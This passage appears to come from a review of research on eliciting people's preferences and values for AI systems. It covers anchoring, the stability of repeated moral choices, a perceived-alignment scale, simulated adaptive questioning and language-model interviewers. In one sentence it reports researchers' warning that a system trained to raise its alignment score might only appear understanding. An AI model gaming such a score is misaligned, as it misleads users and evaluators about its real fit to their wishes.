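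Students with numbers in the lowest fifth of the class offered an average of $16 for the keyboard, while those in the highest fifth offered $56. For each of the six products, students with above-median numbers offered between 57% and 107% more than the rest. The correlation between students' numbers and their offers for the keyboard was 0.52, so the digits accounted for about 27% of the variation in those offers.

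The students ranked the products much more consistently than they priced them. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness. On their account, a person starts with only a rough range of acceptable prices. Someone who would pay between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine might accept an offer at $25 for no particular reason. To be consistent, she then has to value the better wine above $25. Her later answers fit together, but how high they all are depends on her first answer.

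This result is limited evidence that rankings are stable, because one wine was plainly better than the other and the students did not have to trade one advantage against another. Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets did require such a trade-off, and people's rankings of them changed with how they were asked.

Unfamiliarity does not fully explain the effect of the number either. In a second experiment, 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listened to an unpleasant 30-second tone. The researchers asked some of them whether they would, hypothetically, listen to it again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and gave the rest no price. Then, over nine rounds with real payments, everyone named the payment they would require to hear tones of 10, 30 and 60 seconds. People who had first considered 50 cents asked for an average of 60 cents, compared with 40 cents for those who had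 considered 10 cents and 44 cents for those who had seen no price.

All the participants knew exactly what the tone was like before they stated their preferences, yet the arbitrary starting price still mattered. In another paper, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which some people had no settled sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

Later research has found smaller effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis tried the same manipulation and found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries, according to an abstract that Collins quotes in *Replicating anchoring effects*. Maniadis, Tufano and List also reported a failure to replicate, but Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argue in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, on the blog Data Colada, that the new results were entirely consistent with the original ones. Yoon, Fong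 and Dimoka note in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* that anchors reliably affect people's estimates of facts, while studies of preferences have had inconsistent results.

The best overall estimate comes from *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020), which combined 53 studies of what people would pay or accept and found a moderate anchoring effect, smaller than in the early studies. Financial incentives made no discernible difference, which counts against the idea that people follow anchors only when nothing is at stake. The effect was weaker when people were selling and when the anchor was incompatible with the item they were valuing. So an arbitrary number probably moves many people's answers, but a threefold difference like the one for the keyboard is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

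Even a moderate effect matters when comparing fixed and adaptive questions. A fixed questionnaire shows everyone the same amounts. If these raise or lower the answers, they should do so for everyone, so a comparison between Ruth and her neighbour may still be sound. A halving program asks both of them about £450 first, then asks Ruth, who said no, about £250 and her neighbour, who said yes, about £650. If their answers drift towards the amounts they have just seen, the program will exaggerate the difference between them. Ariely and colleagues cite earlier experiments on public goods in which a higher amount in an opening yes/no question raised what people then said they would pay. None of these studies compared a halving procedure with a fixed list, so the size of the problem for adaptive questions is unknown.

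### Practice and feedback

Charles Plott, one of the two economists who repeated the betting experiments in 1979, later proposed that people do have consistent preferences, but need practice, feedback and a reason to pay attention before their choices reflect them. Under this discovered-preference hypothesis, the first price a student puts on an unfamiliar gamble is likely to be impulsive and mistaken.

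The best-known support for this idea comes from trading experiments by another economist, John List. At a sports memorabilia show, List gave each participant one of two items of similar value, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. If owning an item didn't affect how much people liked it, about half should have swapped. Ordinary collectors mostly kept what they were given, while professional dealers swapped much more readily. This comparison alone can't show that practice made the difference, because dealers may have been less attached to objects before they entered the trade, but List's further tests suggested that experience played a part.

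Reversals between choices and prices also depend on the setting. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, studied the effects of markets, incentives and how people give their answers. Collins and James report that Cox and Grether's experiments made reversals less common. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals went in both directions about equally often, which is what random mistakes would produce.

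Ariely and colleagues reach a different conclusion about experience. They report that the anchor's effect did not shrink as people heard more of the tones, and that market forces did not necessarily reduce it. In their explanation, the first answer becomes a precedent, and people keep later answers in line with it. If so, a practised person would look just as consistent as one who had discovered a real preference.

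Consistency after practice therefore doesn't show which account is right. A better test is to start two groups from different arbitrary points and see whether their average answers converge with practice. They should converge if people are discovering preferences they already had, whereas a gap will remain if the first answer has set the level. The gap remained between the groups that heard the tones, but nine rounds in 25 minutes is a short time, and people who name a price for a noise get little feedback on whether it was a good one.

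How far Plott's view applies to AI depends on whether people get useful feedback. Ruth will notice within days if the assistant has archived something she needed, and she can change her answer. But she can't practise deciding what the assistant should do during a gas leak. Someone whose opinion helps train a system for allocating donated organs may never see the result.

### The same kidney question, up to twenty times

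In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated the same question and kept the method of asking mostly the same. Participants read about two fictional patients who both needed a kidney transplant and decided which should get the only available kidney. In the second and larger of two studies, each description gave the years of life the patient would gain, number of elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, hours of work the patient could do after the transplant, and weight.

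Participants completed ten sessions of 60 cases each over two weeks. The researchers designed six cases, three easy and three controversial, to repeat in every session. Each of the six appeared once per session in the first study and twice per session in the second. The researchers swapped the patients between left and right and shuffled the order of their features to make the repeated cases harder to recognise.

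The sessions were demanding, and many people dropped out. Boerstler and colleagues analysed only participants who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 of the 30 people recruited for the first study and 52 of the 82 recruited for the second. The results therefore come from fairly persistent participants, who were concentrated in the United States and had no personal stake in who got a kidney.

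The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers to a case that matched their most common answer. Someone who chose Patient A eight times out of ten would be 80% stable. In the second study, average stability was about 99% for the easy cases and between 85.8% and 87.9% for the controversial ones. In the first study, only one case divided people as much as the researchers had intended, and its stability was 89.7%. So across both studies, between 10% and 14% of answers to the controversial cases went against the person's usual choice (the paper's abstract gives a range of 10–18%). Only five of the 52 people in the second study answered every repeated case the same way each time.

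Stability of 86% is somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because the measure can't fall below 50%. A person who chose by tossing a fair coin 20 times would score about 59% on average, since one side usually comes up more often by chance.

### How well one answer predicts the next

These figures limit how well any method can predict an individual's choices. Take the most divisive case, in which stability was 86.4%. If everyone gave their usual answer exactly 86.4% of the time, two answers by the same person would agree either because both were usual or because both were unusual:

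0.864² + 0.136² = 0.746 + 0.018 = 0.765

So a researcher who used one answer to predict another would be right about 76.5% of the time.

People differed a great deal, however, and this raises the figure. Suppose half the participants never changed their answer and the other half gave their usual one 72.8% of the time. The average would still be 86.4%, but two answers would now agree 100% of the time in the first half and 60% in the second, or 80% overall. In general, if m is the average stability and σ is its standard deviation across people, the rate of agreement is

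m² + (1 − m)² + 2σ²

Boerstler and colleagues report a standard deviation of 14.4 percentage points for this case, so the last term adds 0.04 and the rate rises to about 81%.

A model that has learned a person's usual answer from many observations can do better, and would be right 86.4% of the time. Asking more questions about that case would not improve its accuracy unless the model could also predict on which days the person would answer differently. The table compares these limits with the population baseline of always predicting the more popular patient.

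| Case in the second study | Population baseline | One earlier answer by the same person | The person's usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial 1 | 63% | 80% | 86% |
| Controversial 2 | 53% | 81% | 86% |
| Controversial 3 | 72% | 83% | 88% |
| The three easy cases | 99% or more | 98–99% | 99% or more |

The gap between the first two columns favours the measurement view. In the second controversial case, knowing one earlier answer improves the prediction from 53% to 81%, which could not happen if people made up a new answer each time.

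The table also helps in judging claims about how accurately AI systems predict people's choices. On cases like these, 80% accuracy would be close to the limit for a system that had asked each question once. On the easy cases, a system with 95% accuracy would do worse than one that always guessed the majority answer.

### Why people changed their answers

Inattention seems to explain little of the instability. Answers were no more stable when the analysis included only the slower ones. In the controversial cases, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. In the most divisive case, for instance, they took 13.7 seconds when they departed from it and 9.1 when they did not. People in the second study were also asked to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

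The amount of information to compare did not explain much either. In one easy case, the patients differed on all five features, as they did in the controversial cases, yet stability was 99%.

People's answers tended to be less stable when the decision was closer. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices, with a weight for each feature, and used it to score the two patients in every repeated case. In the controversial cases, the gap between a person's scores for the two patients had a correlation of 0.43 with the stability of their answers. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts this pattern for someone who has fixed weights and makes random errors. Under the formula, a person gives their usual answer 86.4% of the time when the gap is about 1.85.

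Some participants may therefore have had settled preferences and been nearly indifferent between the two patients. Boerstler and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that the outcome still matters to the patients, so a system built on such answers has to detect when a person was indifferent.

The researchers also looked for changes in how people decided. For each person, they trained a separate prediction model on the answers from each session and compared the models on every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of the pairs on average. For simulated people who applied a strict rule without error, the figure was 88.6%. The researchers take the difference as evidence that participants changed how they decided between sessions.

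This comparison can't distinguish changing rules from random errors, because a person with constant weights who made random errors would also score lower than a simulated person who made none. A fairer comparison would give the simulated people the same error rate as the real ones.

Boerstler and colleagues were also surprised that models of two different people agreed almost as often, 73.4% of the time. But they trained these models on all of each person's sessions, whereas each model in the same-person comparison was trained on only one session. With less data, a model picks up more accidental patterns, which lowers its agreement with other models. So people may well resemble their earlier selves more than the six-percentage-point gap suggests.

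### From single answers to questionnaire scores

Questionnaires about values usually combine several answers, unlike a kidney choice, which is a single answer. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and a co-author. In Schwartz's own questionnaires, respondents read descriptions of imaginary people and rate how similar they themselves are to each one. The score for a broad value, such as security or tradition, is the average of the ratings for several descriptions.

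Retest studies of such scores usually report a correlation between two occasions, which is not comparable with a percentage of repeated answers. In the most divisive kidney case, two answers from the same person agreed about 80.6% of the time, while answers from two randomly chosen people would have agreed 50.2% of the time. The retest correlation for that case is therefore (0.806 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or about 0.61.

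Averaging raises this number because random errors partly cancel. If r is the correlation between single answers, the reliability of an average of k answers is

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

If repeated answers to the same question correlate at r = 0.61, averaging the answers from three occasions would give a reliability of about 0.82. Averaging three different items that measure the same value would be equally reliable if the items correlated with each other as strongly. A person's score for security can therefore be stable even if their answers to each item vary considerably.

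This matters for AI because systems have to make individual decisions. Ruth's score for fairness to tenants might hardly change from March to June, yet on a given afternoon she could go either way on whose repair to approve first. Retest figures for a value questionnaire measure the stability of the score, so a program that has to predict her decisions about repairs should have retest figures for those decisions.

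### How researchers validate a scale

A questionnaire needs more than reliability to be useful. The Perceived Value Alignment Scale, which Hegemann and colleagues published in 2026, is a good example of how researchers check the other qualities. Its 13 items ask people who have observed an AI system how much the system seems to share their values, goals and preferences.

Hegemann and colleagues began with 1,429 items from existing questionnaires. They rewrote the items to apply to any system, removed duplicates and irrelevant items, and had seven experts rate the remaining 274 for relevance. They gave the 106 items that passed to participants, 607 according to the abstract. Each participant watched or read about an AI system in one of six scenarios. The systems included an autonomous car, a household robot and a trip-planning chatbot. After removing careless responses, they analysed 518.

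Factor analysis, a method for finding groups of items that people tend to answer alike, then produced two groups. One is about whether the system understands the person, and the other is about whether its actions and results fit what the person wanted. A second sample of 259 people confirmed this structure, with eight items on understanding and five on actions and results.

The scale has high internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.890 for understanding and 0.905 for results. Alpha uses essentially the same formula as above, but r is now the average correlation between different items at one sitting. An average correlation of about 0.66 is enough to give the five items on results an alpha of 0.905. A high alpha shows that answers to the items are correlated, but people might still answer differently next week.

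To check validity, the researchers compared the scale with existing ones. As they expected, people who saw a system as aligned also trusted it more (correlations of about 0.6) and found it less creepy, while a general liking for technology made little difference. They also tested whether scores differed between good and bad behaviour. Some participants saw a travel assistant plan a budget trip to London, England, as the user had asked. Others saw it plan an expensive trip to London, Ontario. The two groups' scores for results differed by almost one standard deviation, and their scores for understanding differed by about half of one.

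All five items on results are complaints, such as "I reject [this system/agent]'s preferred action", while all eight on understanding are favourable. This is a problem because people who tend to agree with everything, or who respond differently to negative wording, could give answers that split the items into two groups even if they had only one underlying opinion. An early version of the results group had one favourable item, about being able to influence the system's decisions, but the researchers dropped it because it fitted poorly. The London test is somewhat reassuring because the mistaken trip affected the two scores to different degrees.

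Hegemann and colleagues left out a retest, reasoning that perceived alignment depends on the interaction and is not a stable trait. That is reasonable for people who keep using a system. But a researcher could show someone the same recorded interaction again two weeks later, and any change in the score would come from the person or the scale.

Participants also judged recordings and transcripts of systems they were not using. One item was about whether they were disappointed by how the system interpreted their input, though they had given it none. All participants came from the United States or Britain. The researchers tested a six-item short form on the same data they had used to construct it.

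More basically, the scale measures how aligned a system seems to someone, not what that person wants. A system could not learn Ruth's spending limit, or what to do with the council's bulletin, from a high score she gave it. The researchers also did not test whether scores predict later behaviour, such as overruling a system or no longer using it. They warn that a system trained to raise its score might learn to appear understanding without being so.

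### What unstable answers imply for the choice of method

A researcher who asks each question once can't tell whether a person's answer would stay the same over time. Boerstler and colleagues think single surveys may be adequate when 80–90% stability is good enough or when people's preferences are clear. For difficult and important decisions, they recommend asking the same people at several different times.

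The benefit of repeating a question depends on how consistently the person answers it. Someone who gives her usual answer 86.4% of the time will give it in at least two of three independent sessions about 95% of the time. For someone who gives her usual answer only 60% of the time, repetition raises the rate to just 65%. In that case, it would be more useful to record that the decision is close than to keep asking until she has chosen one patient more often than the other.

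This evidence doesn't favour adaptive questions over fixed ones, because a fixed questionnaire is just as easy to repeat. The kidney results also suggest a weakness of adaptive designs. An efficient program selects questions whose answers are still hard to predict, and near the end of its search these are often close decisions for the person. Boerstler and colleagues note that answers to difficult cases are the most informative about where a person draws the line, but these answers were also the least stable. If 13.6% of answers go against the person's usual choice, an evenly balanced question yields at most 0.43 bits, compared with 1 bit if the person always answers consistently.

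Adaptive questioning could still use repetition more efficiently by repeating only the close cases on another day. In the kidney study, half the repeated cases were easy, so this would have saved about half the repeats. The advantage is plausible, but none of the experiments described here tested it.

A live interviewer can also point out a contradiction and ask the person to resolve it. Lichtenstein and Slovic did this with the 11 participants who had reversed while playing for money. Six changed one or more answers after a little persuasion. The experimenter showed the other five how their answers could make them lose points. Suppose someone prices the long shot at 700 points and the safe bet at 400, but would rather have the safe bet. The experimenter sells her the long shot for 700, swaps it for the safe bet and buys that back for 400. She has lost 300 points and has no bet, and her answers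 imply that she should be willing to make the same trades again. Three of the five then changed their answers, and two refused to change anything.

The interviews made most people more consistent, but they could become consistent by changing either their choice or their prices. The experimenter also became increasingly directive with those who resisted, so some may have given in to pressure. The same doubt applies when an AI system asks the questions.

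A trial comparing adaptive with fixed questions would need a third group that answers the fixed questionnaire more than once, because repetition alone may improve predictions of people's choices. The choices used to test those predictions should be collected on more than one day, since they will also vary. On cases like the controversial kidney ones, predictions based on perfect knowledge of everyone's usual answers would still be wrong for about one choice in seven.

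## Simulations: adaptive questions put to artificial respondents

When a model wrongly predicts a person's choice, a researcher can't easily tell whether the questions were poor, the model was flawed or the person changed their mind. A simulation lets the researcher tell these apart, because they write a respondent's preferences into a program, question it with different methods and compare what each method learned with those preferences. The same artificial respondent can go through an adaptive interview and a fixed questionnaire without getting tired or remembering the first one, so the researcher can isolate the effect of how each method picks its questions. The drawback is that the researcher also decides what kind of preferences the respondent has, and these may not resemble real people's.

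### Respondents who change their minds or make mistakes

Five of the researchers behind the kidney study used this approach to test adaptive questions under difficult conditions in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024). They created artificial respondents who compared options with 3 to 15 features. Each respondent had a random weight between −1 and 1 for every feature and normally preferred the option with the higher weighted total.

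Each respondent answered up to 50 comparisons. One method picked the pairs at random. Two others picked them adaptively, an approach known in machine learning as active learning. One adaptive method picked the pair closest to a tie under its current estimate, and the other picked the pair with the highest expected information gain. The researchers fitted a linear model to the answers, tested it on 1,000 new pairs and averaged the results over 50 respondents.

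When the respondents kept the same weights and made no mistakes, both adaptive methods predicted their choices better than random questions did. The researchers then changed the respondents' preferences partway through. Some respondents kept only their most important feature, for example, while others switched to entirely new weights.

The effect depended on the number of features and when preferences changed. With five features, when respondents narrowed their preferences to the most important one after 10 answers, the information-gain method was ahead of random questions again within about 10 more answers. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 answers, neither adaptive method beat random questions at any point in the remaining comparisons, and they sometimes did worse.

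All three methods fitted old and new answers together. If a respondent changed after 30 answers, the outdated answers still outnumbered the new ones 30 to 20 at the end. The adaptive methods also used outdated answers to choose new questions. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent answers more weight, but a researcher would do this only if they suspected a change.

Adaptive questions also had less of an advantage when the program's model of respondents was wrong. Some respondents followed if-then rules, such as favouring patients over 50 regardless of exact age, while the model still gave every feature a constant weight. The information-gain method was slightly better than random questions when there were many features, but when there were few, both adaptive methods were about as accurate as random questions or less accurate. The advantage also shrank when respondents relied on features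 that weren't available to the program.

In one experiment, simulated respondents calculated how much better one option was than the other, then added a random error. The information-gain method outperformed random questions even when these errors were large. In another experiment, the respondents' weights varied from one comparison to the next, and the adaptive methods lost their advantage at almost every level of variation.

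Keswani and colleagues conclude that the source of the noise matters, but their two experiments also differed in how much noise they added. By a rough calculation from their five-feature set-up, a σ of 2 in the first experiment would reverse about 12% of answers to random pairs, while a σ of 1 in the second would reverse about 21%. The 12% figure is close to how often people departed from their usual answers in the controversial kidney cases. Errors at that rate would not necessarily cancel the benefit of adaptive questions, as long as people's weights stay constant.

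### Language models as interviewers

Those programs only had to choose pairs of options. An assistant that interviews Ruth in conversation also has to work out which subjects are worth raising. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 21 language models could do this.

They took problems from ten existing tests of subjects such as maths, medicine and social reasoning, and paired each problem with artificial users who wanted the answer explained in different ways. One user might want a diagnosis in plain language with some reassurance, while another might want precise medical terms. Each user's profile listed the aspects of an explanation that mattered to them, with a preferred level and a weight for each. A language model played the user, answering questions briefly and volunteering nothing.

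Each tested model explained the answer under three conditions: knowing nothing about the user, after asking up to five questions, and with the full profile. Another language model graded how well each explanation fitted the profile. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement the questions had achieved:

100 × (score after asking − generic score) / (score with full profile − generic score)

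If the generic explanation scores 3.0, the one based on the full profile scores 4.5, and the one produced after asking questions scores 3.3, the result is 20%. A negative result means the explanation fitted the user worse after the questions than without them.

The result was negative for 61 of the 210 combinations of model and test, or 29%. Each combination is an average over many conversations, so the share of individual conversations that made things worse could be higher or lower, although the paper's abstract describes the figure as 29% of attempts at personalisation. Results ranged from −50.4% for OpenAI's o3 on a logic test to 40.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on competition maths, so even the best combination achieved less than half of the possible improvement. All 21 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

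The models could ask up to five questions but asked only about 1.5 on average. Asking more questions correlated with a better fit (0.445). But when the researchers made the models ask exactly two, four or eight questions, asking more improved the fit in social reasoning and worsened it in maths and science, so the correlation doesn't show that the models generally stopped too soon.

Personalising the explanations also made the models less accurate. They solved 65.2% of problems with no information about the user, 61.8% with the full profile and 60.1% after asking questions. Two-thirds of the loss therefore occurred when the models had the full profile and didn't need to ask anything.

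How closely the artificial users resemble real ones is uncertain, because language models also wrote their profiles. In a check of 20 scenarios, Li, Bose and colleagues report 61.5% accuracy on which aspects were relevant, measured against the majority vote of three human annotators. Guessing would have given about 50%, because half of the aspects were supposed to be relevant.

### Learning which preferences go together

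An interviewer can skip questions when preferences are correlated. Bose, Li and colleagues built a system called Pep that uses these correlations, and tested it on artificial users from four of the PrefDisco tests (*Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models*, 2026).

Each problem had 20 to 30 aspects that a user might care about, but a typical user cared about only two to four. Asking about the aspects directly would be inefficient. If a user cares about three of 25 aspects, five questions about randomly chosen aspects will reveal only 0.6 of the three on average.

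Pep first uses the complete profiles of other users to fit a linear regression for each aspect, which predicts a user's preferred level from their other preferences. For a new user, it starts with the preferences typical of the population. It then asks about the aspect whose answer is most uncertain, or the one whose answer would most reduce uncertainty about the others. After each answer, it updates its predictions for the remaining aspects. After five questions, it predicts the whole profile and passes it to GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, which writes the explanation.

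In one example, two users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. Pep first asks both whether they like a conversational tone. Based on their answers, it next asks the user who likes it about humour and the user who dislikes it about formal definitions. By the fifth question, Pep has found all three of each user's preferences.

Bose and colleagues compared Pep with a language model they trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward), and with asking no questions and giving everyone an explanation suited to the average user. The first three columns of figures show each method's improvement as a share of the improvement possible with a full profile. The last column shows the share of the gap between the population average and a full profile that Pep closed.

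| Subject | Population average, no questions | Reinforcement learning | Pep | Remaining gap closed by Pep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 73.2% | 71.4% | 77.4% | 16% |
| Competition maths | 74.3% | 76.2% | 80.1% | 23% |
| Social reasoning | 82.1% | 71.3% | 87.3% | 29% |
| Commonsense reasoning | 72.4% | 55.2% | 78.2% | 21% |

The paper's abstract emphasises Pep's lead over reinforcement learning, 80.8% against 68.5% on average. The population average is a more demanding comparison because it reaches 75.5% without asking any questions. Pep's five questions added only about five percentage points to that.

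Adaptive questioning accounts for little of this gain. In a separate test, Bose and colleagues kept Pep's regressions but chose the questions at random. After five questions, adaptive choice had closed 24% of the gap between the population average and a full profile, compared with 21% for random choice. Random choice needed six questions to match adaptive choice with five. On the judge's original scale, the best adaptive rule for each subject beat random choice by 0.01 points, while scores typically varied by 0.01 to 0.04 points between trials.

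When the researchers removed the correlations instead, asking questions did little better than using the population average. Most of Pep's benefit therefore came from what it inferred from the answers. A fixed questionnaire could have the same benefit, because an analyst can run the same regressions on the answers to any five questions.

The type of model may partly explain why choosing questions adaptively helped so little. In Pep's regressions, the content of an answer affects the uncertainty of later predictions only because the regression weights are uncertain. This resembles Ruth's numerical ratings, where a researcher could write the best sequence of questions in advance.

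Pep's task was also easier than interviewing Ruth would be. It chose its questions from the same list of aspects that defined the simulated users' preferences, and those users had no other preferences to discover. Ruth's worry about the council's bulletin would not have come up unless someone had already put it on the list. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real people's preferences may also be noisy, inconsistent or changing.

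### When the questions stop changing

Bose and colleagues measured how often two users who gave different answers to the same question then got different follow-up questions. For Pep, this happened 39–62% of the time, depending on the subject. For the system trained by reinforcement learning, it happened at most 28% of the time. In competition maths, that system asked every user the same sequence of questions, so the training had in effect produced a fixed questionnaire.

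Bose and colleagues attribute this to the reward. The system received a single score for the final explanation, after all five questions, and that score did not show which questions had helped. Even with 20 aspects, there are 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480 possible sequences of five questions, before counting the different answers users might give. A sequence that suits most users gets a fairly good reward, and finding better follow-up questions for the rest takes a lot of trial and error. Pep avoids the problem because it learns from complete profiles, which give the right answer for each aspect separately. A reward after every question might also help, but the researchers did not test this.

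The fixed sequence did fairly well. Its 76.2% in competition maths was the system's best result and the only one above the population average. Bose and colleagues say the same preferences recurred across the maths problems often enough for a standard list of questions to work.

CollabLLM, by contrast, which its developers trained to collaborate in conversation generally, changed its follow-up questions 28–75% of the time, and did so more often than Pep in maths and social reasoning. But it achieved only 20–26% of the possible improvement, far below the population average. It tended to ask about general topics, such as the user's background and then how they preferred to learn, so it missed the specific things that mattered to the user. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because CollabLLM had never trained on the preference profiles. Still, its results are a good reason not to judge an interviewer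 by how often its questions change.

### A better fixed list

Random questions are a poor substitute for a well-designed questionnaire. A designer can leave out overlapping questions and use earlier respondents' data to find the most informative ones. Outperforming random questions therefore doesn't show that adaptive questions are better than the best fixed list. Keswani and colleagues suggest that future research compare against a curated list of this kind.

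*Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) made such a comparison. It started with 2,058 personas, each a detailed profile of a real American. For each persona, the language model GPT-5-mini estimated the probability of each of the four possible answers to 91 questions from the World Values Survey. The program treats a new respondent as one of these personas and assigns each persona a probability of being the match. After each answer, it raises the probability of the personas that fit the answer and lowers that of the others.

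The task was to predict each respondent's answers to five of the questions by asking some of the other 86. The fixed version used the same personas as the adaptive one, but it used them to choose a single list of questions to ask everyone.

The researchers first ran the comparison on artificial respondents generated from the personas themselves, so the program's assumptions were correct. They then ran it on the recorded answers of 17,692 real survey respondents, most of whom would not match any persona exactly. The table gives the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the program gave to the respondent's actual answer. Lower numbers are better, and giving all four answers equal probability would score 1.386.

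| Questions asked | Artificial respondents, adaptive | Artificial respondents, fixed list | Real answers, adaptive | Real answers, fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.089 | 1.104 | 1.019 | 1.039 |
| 10 | 1.068 | 1.094 | 1.006 | 1.020 |
| 15 | 1.055 | 1.080 | 1.001 | 0.991 |
| 20 | 1.043 | 1.074 | 0.999 | 0.977 |
| 30 | 1.026 | 1.057 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| 86 (all) | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

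With artificial respondents, adaptive questions predicted better than fixed ones until every question had been asked. Ten adaptive questions did as well as 20 to 30 fixed ones. With real answers, adaptive questions were better after five and ten questions, but the fixed list was better by the time 15 had been asked. The fixed list of 20 questions gave the best predictions of all, better than asking all 86.

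Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the mismatch between real people and the personas. Early answers can lead the adaptive program to a group of personas that resembles the respondent only superficially. It then picks questions to distinguish between members of that group, which makes the mistake harder to correct. A fixed list covers a wider range of subjects regardless of the early answers. Extra questions can do harm for the same reason, since each answer may shift probability towards the wrong personas.

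The differences are small, however. With 20 questions, the typical probability assigned to the correct answer was 37.6% for the fixed list and 36.8% for adaptive questions. The results also depend on a single random selection of five questions to predict. With a different five, the fixed list might overtake adaptive questions at an earlier or later point.

How the program represented people mattered at least as much as how it chose questions. The researchers also ran conventional computerised adaptive tests, after estimating the properties of each question from more than 70,000 respondents. The best of these scored 1.044 after five questions, slightly worse than the persona program's 1.033 after five random questions (lower is better).

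Although the answers in the second comparison came from real people, the interview was still a simulation. The respondents had answered an ordinary survey, and the program looked up their answers in whatever order it selected. The comparison can't show whether people would have answered differently if the questions had followed up on what they had just said.

The number of questions can vary between respondents. *VISTA* (2026) describes a system that stops asking when the best remaining question is expected to yield less than a set fraction of the information expected from the first. One respondent might finish after four questions and another after ten. The system measures information by how much an answer would help predict the responses of interest, so it wouldn't keep asking about matters unrelated to them.

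A researcher studying a whole group can also choose whom to ask. *Whom to Query for What* (2026) presents a program that selects both a question and the people to answer it in each round, then uses their answers to predict everyone else's. When it could ask 10% of the group per round, its accuracy on one dataset was 17.1% higher in relative terms than the best competing method's after one round, and 12.6% higher after four. These gains reflect how the program chose respondents and predicted the answers of people it had not asked, as well as how it chose questions.

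## Short experiments: language models that ask people about a task

Several research groups have had language models question real people, who may forget things, lose patience and contradict themselves, unlike simulated respondents, who know their own preferences and answer whatever a program asks. The sessions lasted from five minutes to about half an hour. These experiments give fairly good evidence that answering questions can work better than writing instructions, but much less evidence on whether the questions need to depend on the person's earlier answers.

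### How GATE works

Li and colleagues call their approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. A language model writes questions for a person, reads the answers and predicts what the person would decide in new cases. The aim is to make this quantity as small as possible, on average across people:

α × C + β × A

C is the effort required of the person, such as the number of words they type. A is the gap between the model's predictions and the person's own judgements, and α and β set how much each matters. Suppose Ruth can either write instructions for five minutes, after which the assistant misplaces 30% of her messages, or answer questions for eight minutes, after which it misplaces 20%. The totals are 5α + 0.3β and 8α + 0.2β. The questions are better only if β is more than 30 times α, meaning she would be willing to spend more than three extra minutes to cut the errors by ten percentage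 points.

GATE doesn't calculate this quantity. Li and colleagues gave every method up to five minutes and compared the predictions. They told the language model GPT-4 what the task was, showed it the conversation so far and instructed it to ask whatever would reveal the most. It asked in one of three ways:

- It invented an example to judge, such as an article called "The Art of Fusion Cuisine".
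- It asked a yes/no question, such as whether the person enjoys articles about health and wellness.
- It asked an open-ended question, such as what the person's hobbies are and why they enjoy them.

People could answer all three at any length. In early trials, the researchers let people chat freely with a model, but it repeated itself or lost track of the task.

Each of the 388 participants dealt with one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text look like valid email addresses. After the session, they judged 16 articles, 28 situations involving bread or 54 possible addresses. GPT-4 then read each person's transcript and estimated the probability that they would say yes to each case. The email task measured people's beliefs about a convention more than their preferences, although the preprint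 by Li and colleagues presented it as gathering software requirements.

| Method | What people did | Next item depends on earlier answers | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Described their views in a paragraph | No | 86 |
| Random articles | Judged articles picked at random | No | 30 |
| Varied articles | Judged articles from 15 groups in turn | No | 31 |
| Invented examples | Judged examples written by GPT-4 | Yes | 80 |
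| Yes/no questions | Answered GPT-4's questions | Yes | 80 |
| Open-ended questions | Answered GPT-4's questions | Yes | 81 |

Only people in the article task judged articles chosen at random or for variety. The paper appeared at a conference in 2025, but its data are from 2023, when GPT-4 was new.

### Measuring how quickly predictions improve

Li and colleagues base their main measure on p(correct), the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. When GPT-4 gives a 0.8 probability that Ruth will like an article, p(correct) is 0.8 if she likes it and 0.2 if she doesn't.

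The researchers plotted how much the average p(correct) had risen after each minute and measured the area under the curve. Suppose one method raises the average by 0.08 in the first minute, 0.02 in the second and nothing after that, while another raises it by 0.02 in each of five minutes. Both finish 0.10 higher, but the areas are 0.43 and 0.25, so the faster method gets the better score.

This measure can also rise just because GPT-4 becomes more confident. If GPT-4 favours the right answer for seven articles out of ten and always gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.6, its average p(correct) is 0.54. If it raises that probability to 0.9 without changing any of its answers, the average becomes 0.66. A second measure, AUROC, avoids this by estimating how often GPT-4 assigns a higher probability to a case the person accepts than to one they reject. The improvements were smaller and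 more variable on AUROC, particularly for open-ended questions.

### Where asking questions helped

On the main measure, open-ended questions beat every input that Li and colleagues compared with GATE in the article task, including both sets of labelled articles. They also beat written instructions for email addresses, but only matched them for the bread situations. All three kinds of question improved on GPT-4's guesses before it knew anything about the person, although for email addresses the improvement was statistically significant only with the invented examples.

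Some of GATE's advantage was speed. After the full five minutes, it was still generally ahead, but not always significantly, and its predictions had largely stopped improving. People found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing instructions, and often less.

GPT-4's first guesses are probably easier to beat than the population baseline. Participants' answers to the test questions had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, so always guessing the majority answer would be right at most about 78% of the time.

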